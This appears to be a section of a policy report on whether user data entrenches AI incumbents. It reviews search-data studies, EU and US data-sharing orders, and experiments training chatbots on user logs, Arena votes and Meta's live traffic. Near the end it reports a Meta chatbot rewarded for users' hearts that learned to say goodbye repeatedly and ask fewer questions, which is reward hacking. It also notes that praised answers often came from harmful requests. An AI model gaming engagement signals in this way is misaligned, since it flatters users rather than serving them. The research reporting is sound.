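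In retail, *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) used Amazon's weekly forecasts of product sales to compare the effects of having a longer sales history for each product and having more products in the same category. In theory, the part of the forecast error that more data can reduce should shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of either kind of data, so four times as much data would halve it. Longer histories improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns, but adding products made almost no difference in most categories.

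Forecasts also improved over time for reasons unrelated to either kind of data, presumably because Amazon improved its methods. The study covers only Amazon, which was already enormous, so it can't show how a small shop would fare. Shoppers also don't see sales forecasts, so although better forecasts may keep products in stock and reduce costs, they affect customers less directly than better search results do.

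Search offers some evidence that different kinds of data reinforce each other. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, returned to Yahoo's records and found that the engine learned more efficiently across users when it had more data on each one. They warn that studies that ignore this may underestimate the advantage of large firms. This effect would also make learning both from each user and from all users, the combination Hagiu and Wright worried about, more valuable than the two effects added together.

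### How users respond to quality

A data flywheel also depends on users noticing better results and switching to the service that provides them. Allcott and colleagues tested this on 2,354 Americans, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches on desktop computers. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches.

The researchers asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them act on the choice. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users accepted. After the payments ended, a third of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing. Most of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected.

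For some of the people paid to use Bing, the extension secretly made the results worse by reversing the order of the ordinary links on each page. They rated Bing's quality lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9, so the result is consistent with no effect or a drop of up to 9 points. Google's own experiments, revealed in the antitrust case, had also suggested that much worse results would cost it little revenue.

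Allcott and colleagues then combine the two parts in a model of the American desktop market, including the feedback in which more users generate more data and more data improves quality. The table shows Google's predicted share under different changes, with Bing holding the rest.

| Change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% |
| Google shares its click and query data | 88.9% |
| Users of Google's Chrome browser must choose an engine | 87.6% |
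| No inertia and no mistaken beliefs about quality | 75.7% |
| The same, with data sharing | 75.6% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% |

Data feedback amplified the effects of other changes on market shares by only about 1%. In the earlier arithmetic on leads, that corresponds to an m of about 0.01, far below the 1 at which a market tips. Even when Allcott and colleagues assumed the strongest response to quality that their experiment allowed, data sharing mattered much less than defaults and people's beliefs about Bing.

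This is the best evidence against a self-reinforcing lead in search, but it leaves the most pessimistic theory, Prüfer and Schottmüller's, largely untested. In their model, data make future inventions cheaper. Allcott and colleagues measured how more clicks improve an existing system's rankings, and did not model how either company would change its investment in new technology. Their experiment also excluded phones. Microsoft supplied the search logs, three of the economists used to work at Microsoft Research, and one has consulted for Google in litigation.

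### Orders that make Google share its data

Courts and regulators have been less willing to dismiss the value of user data. A US federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, and Judge Amit Mehta ordered remedies in September 2025. Rijo reports that the court found Google receives nine times as many queries as all its rivals combined and collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing would in 17.5 years.

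Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some data from its web index and some of its records of how users interact with results, but no advertising data. He refused to make Google sell Chrome. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing during the appeal. In July 2026, American courts were still working on these remedies, according to *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary from Wolters Kluwer.

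The European Union has written much more detailed rules. Its Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer rival search engines anonymised data on queries, rankings, views and clicks. Google began selling such a dataset in March 2024, but included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, this approach removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, and there was no meaningful uptake of the dataset.

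The lack of buyers for Google's data is some evidence that the rare queries missing from it are valuable. Google was offering about 30 billion rows per quarter, and its rivals hardly wanted them. But the data had other faults. It was 4.5 months old on average and recorded no location more precise than a country (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*).

On July 16, 2026, the Commission told Google what it must provide instead.

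| | Google's offer | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Only those that at least 30 signed-in users typed | Rare queries too, unless they are very long or contain rare terms |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As little as seven days |
| Location | Country | Region |
| Maximum access | Three years | Five years |
| Price | Based on the data's value | Based on the cost of sharing, plus a limited return |
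| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they offer web search |

The rule on rare terms removes details such as names, passwords and street addresses. A query made up of ordinary words, such as "quiet dentist open sunday near station", can remain even if only one person ever typed it. To protect that person, Google must remove usernames and exact times and ensure that at least 1,000 users share the same combination of location, device type and language. Wolters Kluwer notes that Google may link at most three queries from the same person, so recipients will get very little of the data on individual users that made Yahoo's learning more efficient.

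Providers of AI chatbots qualify for Google's data, but only to improve the systems that find relevant web pages when a chatbot looks up current information. The European Commission forbids recipients to train general-purpose AI models on the data. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other records, and the contracts require a test before a model's release to check that it does not reproduce the data. A new AI firm could therefore use Google's data to build a better search tool, but not to post-train its main language model.

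To receive the data, a firm must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU over the past year. It must also have operated there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised more than €50 million. It must pass an independent audit before it receives the data and further audits afterwards. These conditions protect privacy, but they also limit the order's benefits mainly to companies that already have some users and money.

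Because the price depends on costs, Google will make very little profit from licensing its data, while better data could strengthen its rivals. Wolters Kluwer argues that this gives Google an incentive to delay sharing the data or to make it less useful. Mähl complains that no outside auditor will check Google's figures for its costs or for what its filters remove.

Google says it objects on privacy grounds. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said that Europeans' searches would go to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation (AP, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*, 2026). In late September, Google challenged the order in the EU's General Court and asked the court to suspend it, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling...* (2026).

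Sharing under the order is not due to begin until January 2027, so nobody can yet measure its effect. Allcott and colleagues' model predicts almost no effect on Google's market share, even though their version of sharing gives Bing all the data, with no filters or delays. But that prediction is about Bing, and according to the curve from Bing's logs, an engine with very little data would improve much more than Bing. Its existing users would benefit even if nobody left Google.

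### How conversations differ from clicks

An AI entrant starts in a better position than a new search engine. A search engine with no clicks on a query lacks one of its best signals for choosing which page to show. A language model can often answer a new kind of request well because it learned about the subject, and about language in general, during pretraining. Under a pretraining cap, entrants and incumbents would share much of this ability, so rare requests may give incumbents less of an advantage than they do in search.

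On the other hand, each record may teach a language model more. Amazon learned little about one kettle from sales of another, but training a model to fix one kind of programming error may help it fix others. A user who explains what is wrong with an answer also provides more information than someone who clicks on the third search result. But that information is harder to use, because a search engine can respond to clicks by reordering existing pages, while an AI firm has to work out what a better answer would have been. For these reasons, the gain of one or two points per tenfold increase in searches is not a reliable guide to the gain from more conversations.

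Users may also care more about quality in AI products than in search. If the first search result is bad, trying the next one takes a second, which may be why people in the experiment put up with reversed rankings. An agent that breaks a company's software after an hour of work is a much bigger problem, and the company may be paying for the agent. Evidence from search could therefore understate how readily AI users switch, especially businesses that compare products before they buy. For casual use of a free chatbot, habit and defaults may matter as much as they do in search.

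Some entrants have also borrowed what the leader learned from its users. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a smaller search company that used the market leader's autocomplete service to produce its own search suggestions. Language model developers can do the equivalent by training on a stronger model's answers, which can contain far more information than a list of suggestions or links. The European order tries to prevent this kind of copying in search by barring recipients from using the data to systematically replicate Google's results.

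If a regulator extended the European approach to chatbots, conversations would be much harder to share than searches. The Commission's method deletes long queries and rare terms, and it breaks up sequences from the same person. Useful conversations are often long, detailed and spread over many turns, so the same filters would remove most of what makes them worth training on. Weaker filters would expose more about users. Talus (2026), the chair of the European Data Protection Board, warned the Commission in a letter about the draft search rules that such measures might not make data sufficiently anonymous in other circumstances.

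## Experiments that train models on logged conversations and votes

AI firms publish few of their users' conversations, so outside researchers depend on public collections to study what models can learn from them. Most of their experiments use WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million conversations. WildChat contains conversations from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer.

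*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes WildChat as closer to everyday use than the Arena data, with longer conversations and more complex instructions. Arena visitors come mainly to test the models, so their conversations are shorter and include more odd or badly defined tasks. Most conversations in both collections are with models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna-13B.

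### What users' reactions contain

Users often repeat a request after getting an answer, but they rarely rate the answer. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat. Excluding the first message of each conversation, about 36% repeated a request with some new indication of what the user wanted, and fewer than 2% expressed satisfaction. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, counted only explicit feedback and found it in about 18% of follow-up messages, nearly all of it negative.

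Users rarely praise answers, and their praise doesn't always mean the answer was good. Liu and colleagues found that many of the praised answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from conversations in which the user was trying to get the model to do something harmful. A firm that simply rewarded praised answers would encourage its model to comply with such requests.

Complaints can mislead too, for example when a model rightly refuses a request and the user objects. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels of this kind in a dataset of 186,000. A reward model trained with the corrections preferred a proper refusal in 90% of test cases, compared with 29% for one trained without them. Since a few hundred bad labels had this effect, even a firm with many logs needs to check them carefully.

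Other complaints are reasonable but reflect one user's preferences. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe may add later that it should be vegan, which is no reason to give everyone a vegan recipe. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to classify complaints from real conversations. It classified only 48% as reasons to change the answer for everyone who asked the same question.

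### What feedback adds to the requests themselves

Jin and colleagues' experiment helps separate the value of users' requests from that of their reactions. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already post-trained. They kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's own. Where a user had asked again with feedback, Llama revised its answer to reflect that feedback. They then trained Llama to prefer the revised answer to the original using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

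For comparison, they trained another copy on rewrites that Llama produced without the feedback. In a different method, an existing reward model picked the best and worst of many new answers to each request. In one version, they gave the reward model a summary of what the user had seemed to like in earlier conversations.

| Training | New WildChat requests | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
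| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with user summaries | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The WildChat column gives the percentage of cases in which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original one. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are standard tests of open-ended requests, also scored by an AI judge. In a small test, ten people preferred the model trained on feedback to the original Llama 73% of the time.

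Feedback added 5.7 points on new requests from WildChat's users but only 0.5 and 1.2 points on the standard tests, so it mostly helped Llama please people like those in the logs. Most of Llama's improvement came from training on real requests and filtering the results with a reward model, which a firm can do without knowing how users reacted. On the standard tests, a reward model with no information about the users did far better than rewriting with their feedback.

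Jin and colleagues also reported that training on feedback raised Llama's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8, but this feedback came from simulated users. The researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, in which paid annotators had marked the faulty steps, and generated messages that pointed out the errors. This is evidence that corrections can teach reasoning, but any firm could buy corrections of this kind.

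Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found small gains on general tests from real conversations. Their method doesn't need rewrites. It compares how likely the model finds each token of the logged answer before and after it sees the user's next message:

log p(token | conversation, next message) − log p(token | conversation).

If a user asks for "YES or NO" and complains when the model answers "YES, water is wet", the model assigns the extra words a lower probability once it has seen the complaint. Training then makes those words less likely in future. If the user's next message is about something else, seeing it barely changes the probabilities, so training barely changes the model.

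The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected because they contained feedback. The model improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on five measures covering instruction following, writing, knowledge, mathematics and code. With 14,000 conversations picked at random, it improved less on instruction following and got slightly worse at mathematics and code. When the researchers instead trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of those answers came from models weaker than Qwen3-4B, and users had often been unhappy with them.

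### When feedback makes a model worse

Liu and colleagues got mixed results from a similar idea. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to users' requests, and trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate them. Each training set had 20,000 conversations. In one version GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint about the original answer, and in the others it saw only the request. These are the results with WildChat:

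| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Conversations with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, with complaints shown to GPT-4o-mini | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote for the test, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. Training on users' complaints improved results on MT-Bench but worsened them on WildBench. The best training data for WildBench were a stronger model's answers to random requests.

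Liu and colleagues suggest that the complaints may have taught the models to guess at unspoken wishes, which does not help when the request already spells out what the user wants. The model could learn this from the vegan recipe, for example, because it is trained to give that recipe in response to a request that never mentioned vegans. Errors in finding the complaints may also be part of the problem. When the researchers checked their automatic detector against complete conversations they had labelled by hand, it missed almost two thirds of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

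Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, tried to limit the damage from bad logs. Their system, UNO, turns each user's reaction into short rules, such as "use a non-technical news style", and groups similar requests. The model then predicts the rules without seeing the logs. If the predictions are close, UNO trains a small add-on to answer such requests. If they are far off, the logs could contain either something new or just noise, so UNO trains a critic to suggest revisions and leaves the answering model unchanged.

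They tested UNO mainly on logs from simulated users, with two models and four kinds of task. UNO improved the scores in all eight cases, by between 0.8 and 6.1 points on a normalised scale. Ordinary DPO on the same data made the model worse in five of the eight, once by 14 points, and so did imitation. UNO also did better than the alternatives on real WildChat conversations, but the judge was the reward model that Peng and colleagues had trained on WildChat, so that test favours methods that fit WildChat's users.

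Entrants can use published methods like these as easily as incumbents can. The results suggest that logs are worth little to a firm that trains on them carelessly.

### Why an AI judge may miss what users notice

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that relying on AI judges has led researchers to underrate feedback. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and asked models to improve the answers, with and without seeing the complaint. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from 26% to 53%.

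The researchers then looked at cases where only the version written with the complaint had fixed the problem. When asked which version was better, a stronger Gemini model chose the corrected one 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's answers and 54% of the time for Qwen's. Studies that rely on such judges could therefore miss a real benefit.

This evidence also has weaknesses. Another AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations it agreed only slightly with a human checker. The researchers also revised answers without training a model on the results. But they repeated the comparison on answers with errors they had deliberately inserted, where the human check agreed well with the judge. In that test, complaints raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% for Qwen.

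In both experiments, the stronger model gained less from each complaint because it could find more of the problems itself. If this continues, feedback will lose value as models improve, but the remaining problems will be harder to find without users. As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error unaided, and 72% of the time when it had needed the complaint. An entrant that replaced users with an AI judge would therefore get the least reliable judgments on the problems where user feedback helps most.

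### Whether more data and more users keep helping

Peng and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of WildChat feedback and found that accuracy rose with the number of examples. For the same number of examples, accuracy was also higher when the examples came from ten times as many users. Jin and colleagues likewise got better results with a few conversations from each of 1,268 users than with the same amount of data from ten heavy users.

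This result favours firms with a broad user base, but it comes from a much smaller scale than the one at which incumbents compete. Wang and colleagues note that a commercial service may process millions of sessions a day, more than WildChat contains in total. A benefit from going from ten users to a thousand is weak evidence that going from ten million to a hundred million would also help.

The reward model also suggests what kinds of ability a model can learn from users' reactions. Peng and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 requests from a different public dataset, so WildChat contributed only its signals. Llama's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with a conventional reward model. The conventional one was built on an older model, which may explain part of the difference. With the WildChat reward model, Llama gained about 8 points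 on each of two tests of open-ended requests, 2 and 4 points on two mathematics tests, and 1 point on a test of knowledge.

Llama improved this much only when it kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. When the researchers scored one fixed batch of its early answers and trained it on those, the average rose by just half a point. A reward model can therefore apply old user reactions to answers that no user has seen, which should keep a firm's logs useful for longer.

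Wang and colleagues ran a small version of the data flywheel, in which a model learned from one batch of simulated users, answered a second batch, and learned from their reactions too. The model improved on most kinds of task. They also observed that a better model draws fewer complaints, and so collects less training data, but the complaints are more informative. If real users behave the same way, an incumbent's data will grow more slowly than its audience as its product improves.

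Learning about a single user seems to need very little data. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual answers, and after 50 exchanges their model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. Real people's tastes are more complicated, but this suggests that the switching cost in Hagiu and Wright's model could be low for matters of style, because a new assistant might learn a user's style preferences within weeks.

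### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena offers a rare view of how user data is distributed among competing firms. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the Arena's leaderboard and had complained that its model appeared too rarely.

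"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from Chatbot Arena and Google 19.2%. Proprietary models together received 61.4%, while 83 models with public weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 68 times as much data as a group of leading academic and non-profit laboratories. These shares count the comparisons in which each developer's models took part. Each comparison involves two models, so two firms can receive the same prompt.

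Several of the Arena's practices contributed to this:

- **Frequency.** On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons. The highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.
- **Private tests.** Some developers could test several unreleased versions at once, and each version brought in more prompts. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.
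- **Removals.** The Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, and it removed open models more often than proprietary ones.
- **Hosting.** A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the model receives. One whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from its comparisons.

To test how much Arena data helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model on about 166,000 examples each. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own post-training data. They then compared the models' answers with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

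| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled. The first 50,000 or so Arena examples added 19 percentage points, and the next 66,000 added only 7. The training set stayed the same size, so each Arena example replaced one of Cohere's, which may partly explain the smaller second gain.

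Singh and colleagues interpreted the flat scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, as a sign that the model had overfitted to the Arena. That may be too harsh, because most of what MMLU tests comes from pretraining, and a model could become much more useful in conversation without scoring any higher. Arena visitors are an unusual group that includes many developers and people who like puzzles, and one sample of 33,000 conversations mentioned Star Trek dozens of times but never mentioned Chaucer. A better check would have used open-ended requests from people who don't visit the Arena.

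Some of the advantage could come from seeing the same questions again. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. The mix of questions also kept changing. For example, the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Recent data would help a firm more than older data with both the repeated questions and the changing mix.

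The Arena's organisers dispute several of these findings. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the share of open models at 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% total of Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and open-source models. LMArena also rejects their estimate that a developer could gain about 100 points on the leaderboard by testing ten versions privately and publishing the best.

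Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors prefer good answers, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best models. This is a reasonable policy for a website, but it also works like a data flywheel because better models get more data. According to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta...*, Arena's organisers point out that they have publicly released millions of conversations. Singh and colleagues kept their estimates of the data shares and of the gain from training in the version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* that appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

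The dispute has not settled whether large firms trained on their Arena data. The experiment shows only that doing so could have improved their models' answers to a fixed set of prompts, as judged by an AI model. Arena conversations are a small addition to the user logs that a company such as OpenAI already has, but they may be most of the user data available to a laboratory without a popular product.

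### A company assistant with few complaints

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a product with far fewer users, an internal assistant at the chip company NVIDIA. The assistant is open to more than 30,000 employees and answers about 2,000 questions a week. In three months it collected 1,224 ratings, 495 of them negative.

The team looked for failures that it could trace to one part of the system. The router, which selects the specialised source to handle each question, had sent a question about vacation days in Canada to a source on public holidays instead of one on company policies. The part that rephrases questions before searching had expanded RESS, the company's abbreviation for Real Estate and Site Services, into "Resource Planning". These two kinds of error explained fewer than 9% of the negative ratings.

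For the router, the team combined 32 corrected mistakes with 729 other examples, removed duplicates, and trained on 60% of what remained, or about 410. The original router, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, chose correctly 96% of the time. A version with 8 billion parameters managed only 14% before training. Training on users' data raised this to 96%, matching the original with a model that was cheaper to run and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26.

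For rephrasing, the team had four good examples of failure. It gave them to a much larger Llama model, which wrote 5,000 similar ones. After training on most of these, the small model rephrased 77.5% of questions correctly, compared with 73.8% for the large model it replaced. But the test questions came from the same synthetic set, so these scores measure how well the small model learned the synthetic examples, and employees may have noticed a smaller difference.

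In both cases, NVIDIA used a handful of complaints to identify what to fix, then trained mostly on other data. An entrant with one willing business customer could collect that many complaints in a few months. But complaints from one company would do little to improve another company's assistant, because NVIDIA's abbreviations and holiday rules, for example, are of no use elsewhere.

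## Tests on live users of chat products

Most of the experiments on public logs relied on an AI judge to decide whether training had helped. A company with a popular product can instead run an A/B test, which randomly gives some users a new model and others the old one and compares what they do. Few companies publish the results. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. It describes work at Meta on a feature of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that lets people create AI characters and chat with them, mainly for entertainment and companionship.

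The team produced 15 versions of the model in a little over a year, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Each version started from Llama 3.1 70B. The project resembles development under a pretraining cap because the base model stayed the same while the post-training changed.

### From conversations to a new model

Meta's users send far more messages than the team could train on, so each cycle begins by discarding most of them. Software removes conversations that raise privacy or safety concerns, then drops near-duplicate prompts. The team then adjusts the sample so that, for example, at least 10% of it is opening exchanges and no character supplies more than 3%.

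Paid annotators then read the sampled conversations, along with each character's description, and pick the more engaging of two possible replies. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite bad replies. Other annotators chat with the characters themselves and judge each reply as it comes. The team filters out pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to score replies higher just for being long or full of emojis.

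The annotators' choices train the main reward models. Smaller models learn from real users' behaviour to predict how a user would react to a given reply, for example by continuing the chat within ten minutes, tapping a thumbs-up or sending a heart.

The chat model goes through three rounds of training. In the first, the reward model scores several replies to each recent user prompt, and the chat model learns to imitate the best one. Some of those replies come from a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained in parallel but did not deploy, an advantage that does not depend on having users. The second, a short round of DPO, fixes urgent safety and style problems. The third is reinforcement learning, in which the chat model writes new replies to real, unfinished conversations and the reward model scores them.

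Finally, the team runs a week-long A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on each model, and reports two measures. Engagement breadth is the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. Engagement depth is the amount of activity, such as messages sent, averaged over only the users who were active.

### Eight live tests

The table gives the percentage change in each measure from the previous model, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows how often the reward model scored the new version's replies to user prompts higher.

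| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (August 2024) | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2% |
| 9 (September) | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6% |
| 10 (September) | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7% |
| 11 (October) | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5% |
| 12 (November) | +0.1 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7% |
| 13 (January 2025) | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8% |
| 14 (February) | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1% |
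| 15 (March) | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions beat their baseline. Seven did so on breadth and seven on depth, but only six improved on both, and only four improved on both by more than chance could easily explain. Still, the best results are large, and some came in later tests. If every gain lasted, the eight tests together would increase breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%.

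User data explain only part of these gains. The team also made three changes that an entrant could copy. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and that feature alone accounts for its gain in breadth. Version 10 began to offer pictures unprompted, which the team considers the main reason for its improvement. In a separate test, changing the reinforcement learning method added 1.5% to breadth with the same data.

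Other improvements came before the product's public release. Between versions 2 and 7, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 7.5%. Human judges chose version 3 over OpenAI's GPT-4o in 37.4% of comparisons and chose version 7 over it in 46.2%. In those months the team relied mostly on employees and paid testers, and ran a few small trials on real users.

Public traffic helped most visibly with faults that a small team might not think to look for. For example, the model often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. After the team built training data from these failures and corrected the reward model's bias towards English, the failure rate on a hard test set dropped from 75% to 1.5%.

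None of this made the model better at mathematics or programming. Version 7 scored below the Llama model it started from on all eight benchmarks the paper compares. It scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against Llama's 68.0%, and 66.6% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, against Llama's 86.0%. Later versions recovered some of the loss. Version 14 reached 58.7% on MATH and slightly passed Llama on general knowledge, but its MBPP score fell further, to 55.8%.

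### Fresh conversations and stale ones

To isolate the effect of the data's age, Meta trained two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other.

Only a firm with current users has current traffic, which seems to favor incumbents. But a prompt here is a whole conversation up to the next reply, so it includes the model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. Conversations with an old version are full of that version's habits, and language models copy the style of whatever conversation they are in. In Meta's emoji experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, so the model got no reward for using them, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over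 120 training steps. The team attributes the increase to the model copying emojis from earlier turns.

Recent prompts may therefore have worked better because they contained the model's own recent style, or because people had started to talk about different things. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the difference matters a lot to an entrant. An entrant could get conversations in its newest model's style by paying people to chat with that model, but those conversations would not reflect how the public's interests change from month to month.

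The annotators' judgments also became outdated. A reward model trained on comparisons up to late September 2024 predicted 72.5% of that batch's choices correctly when annotators judged finished conversations. On the next three batches, from October to December, its accuracy was between 56% and 58%. For comparisons that annotators made while chatting, accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, the level expected by chance. Training on each new batch restored accuracy without reducing it on older batches.

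A firm that buys its training signal has to keep buying it, as Meta did despite its many users. Annotation may be cheaper than this suggests, though, because reward models trained on one annotator's choice per pair did about as well as those trained only on pairs where three annotators agreed.

### Why users' reactions mislead

Meta's users give thumbs-up and heart reactions for free, so it is surprising that the team paid annotators for its primary reward. The team also explored predictions of users' reactions but found them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues give four reasons.

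People seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question because they wait for the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to write at length instead of asking what the user meant. Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of a conversation, when users say thanks or good night, and training then rewards pleasantries. Because the proportion of positive reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image requests, a reward model can score well by detecting the activity rather than the quality of the reply. A reaction may also reflect earlier turns, since someone who has enjoyed the conversation so far may tap a heart on a dull reply.

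More users would not solve any of these problems. With a hundred times as many thumbs-up ratings, a reward model would estimate more precisely how much users like goodbyes, but its judgments of quality would be just as wrong. The team used two of the predictions, for thumbs-up and for continued chats, only as extra scores when choosing replies to imitate. Both had agreed closely with the annotators' preferences in a small study, which suggests that they added little to what the annotators had already supplied.

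*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when a firm rewards a model directly for users' reactions. Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can put a heart on an answer. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it, at three different weights, with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested the three resulting models on real users, with about a million prompts each.

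| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye on every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, so the model learned to say it.

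The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who give more of them are more likely to stay. In their data, giving hearts to an additional 10% of messages is associated with 8% better odds of still being active in the second week. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages would improve those odds by only about 0.02%.

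Scale matters for this kind of signal. The training set contained 100,000 messages with hearts. Since about one message in a thousand gets a heart, collecting that many takes about 100 million messages of traffic, which few entrants have. The resulting reward model let Meta predict users' response to a model before releasing it. Across ten earlier models that had not been trained on hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests.

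A compute cap would hardly hinder such work. The reinforcement learning ran for one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed 2 to 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half of what MIRI's draft agreement would allow for a post-training run.

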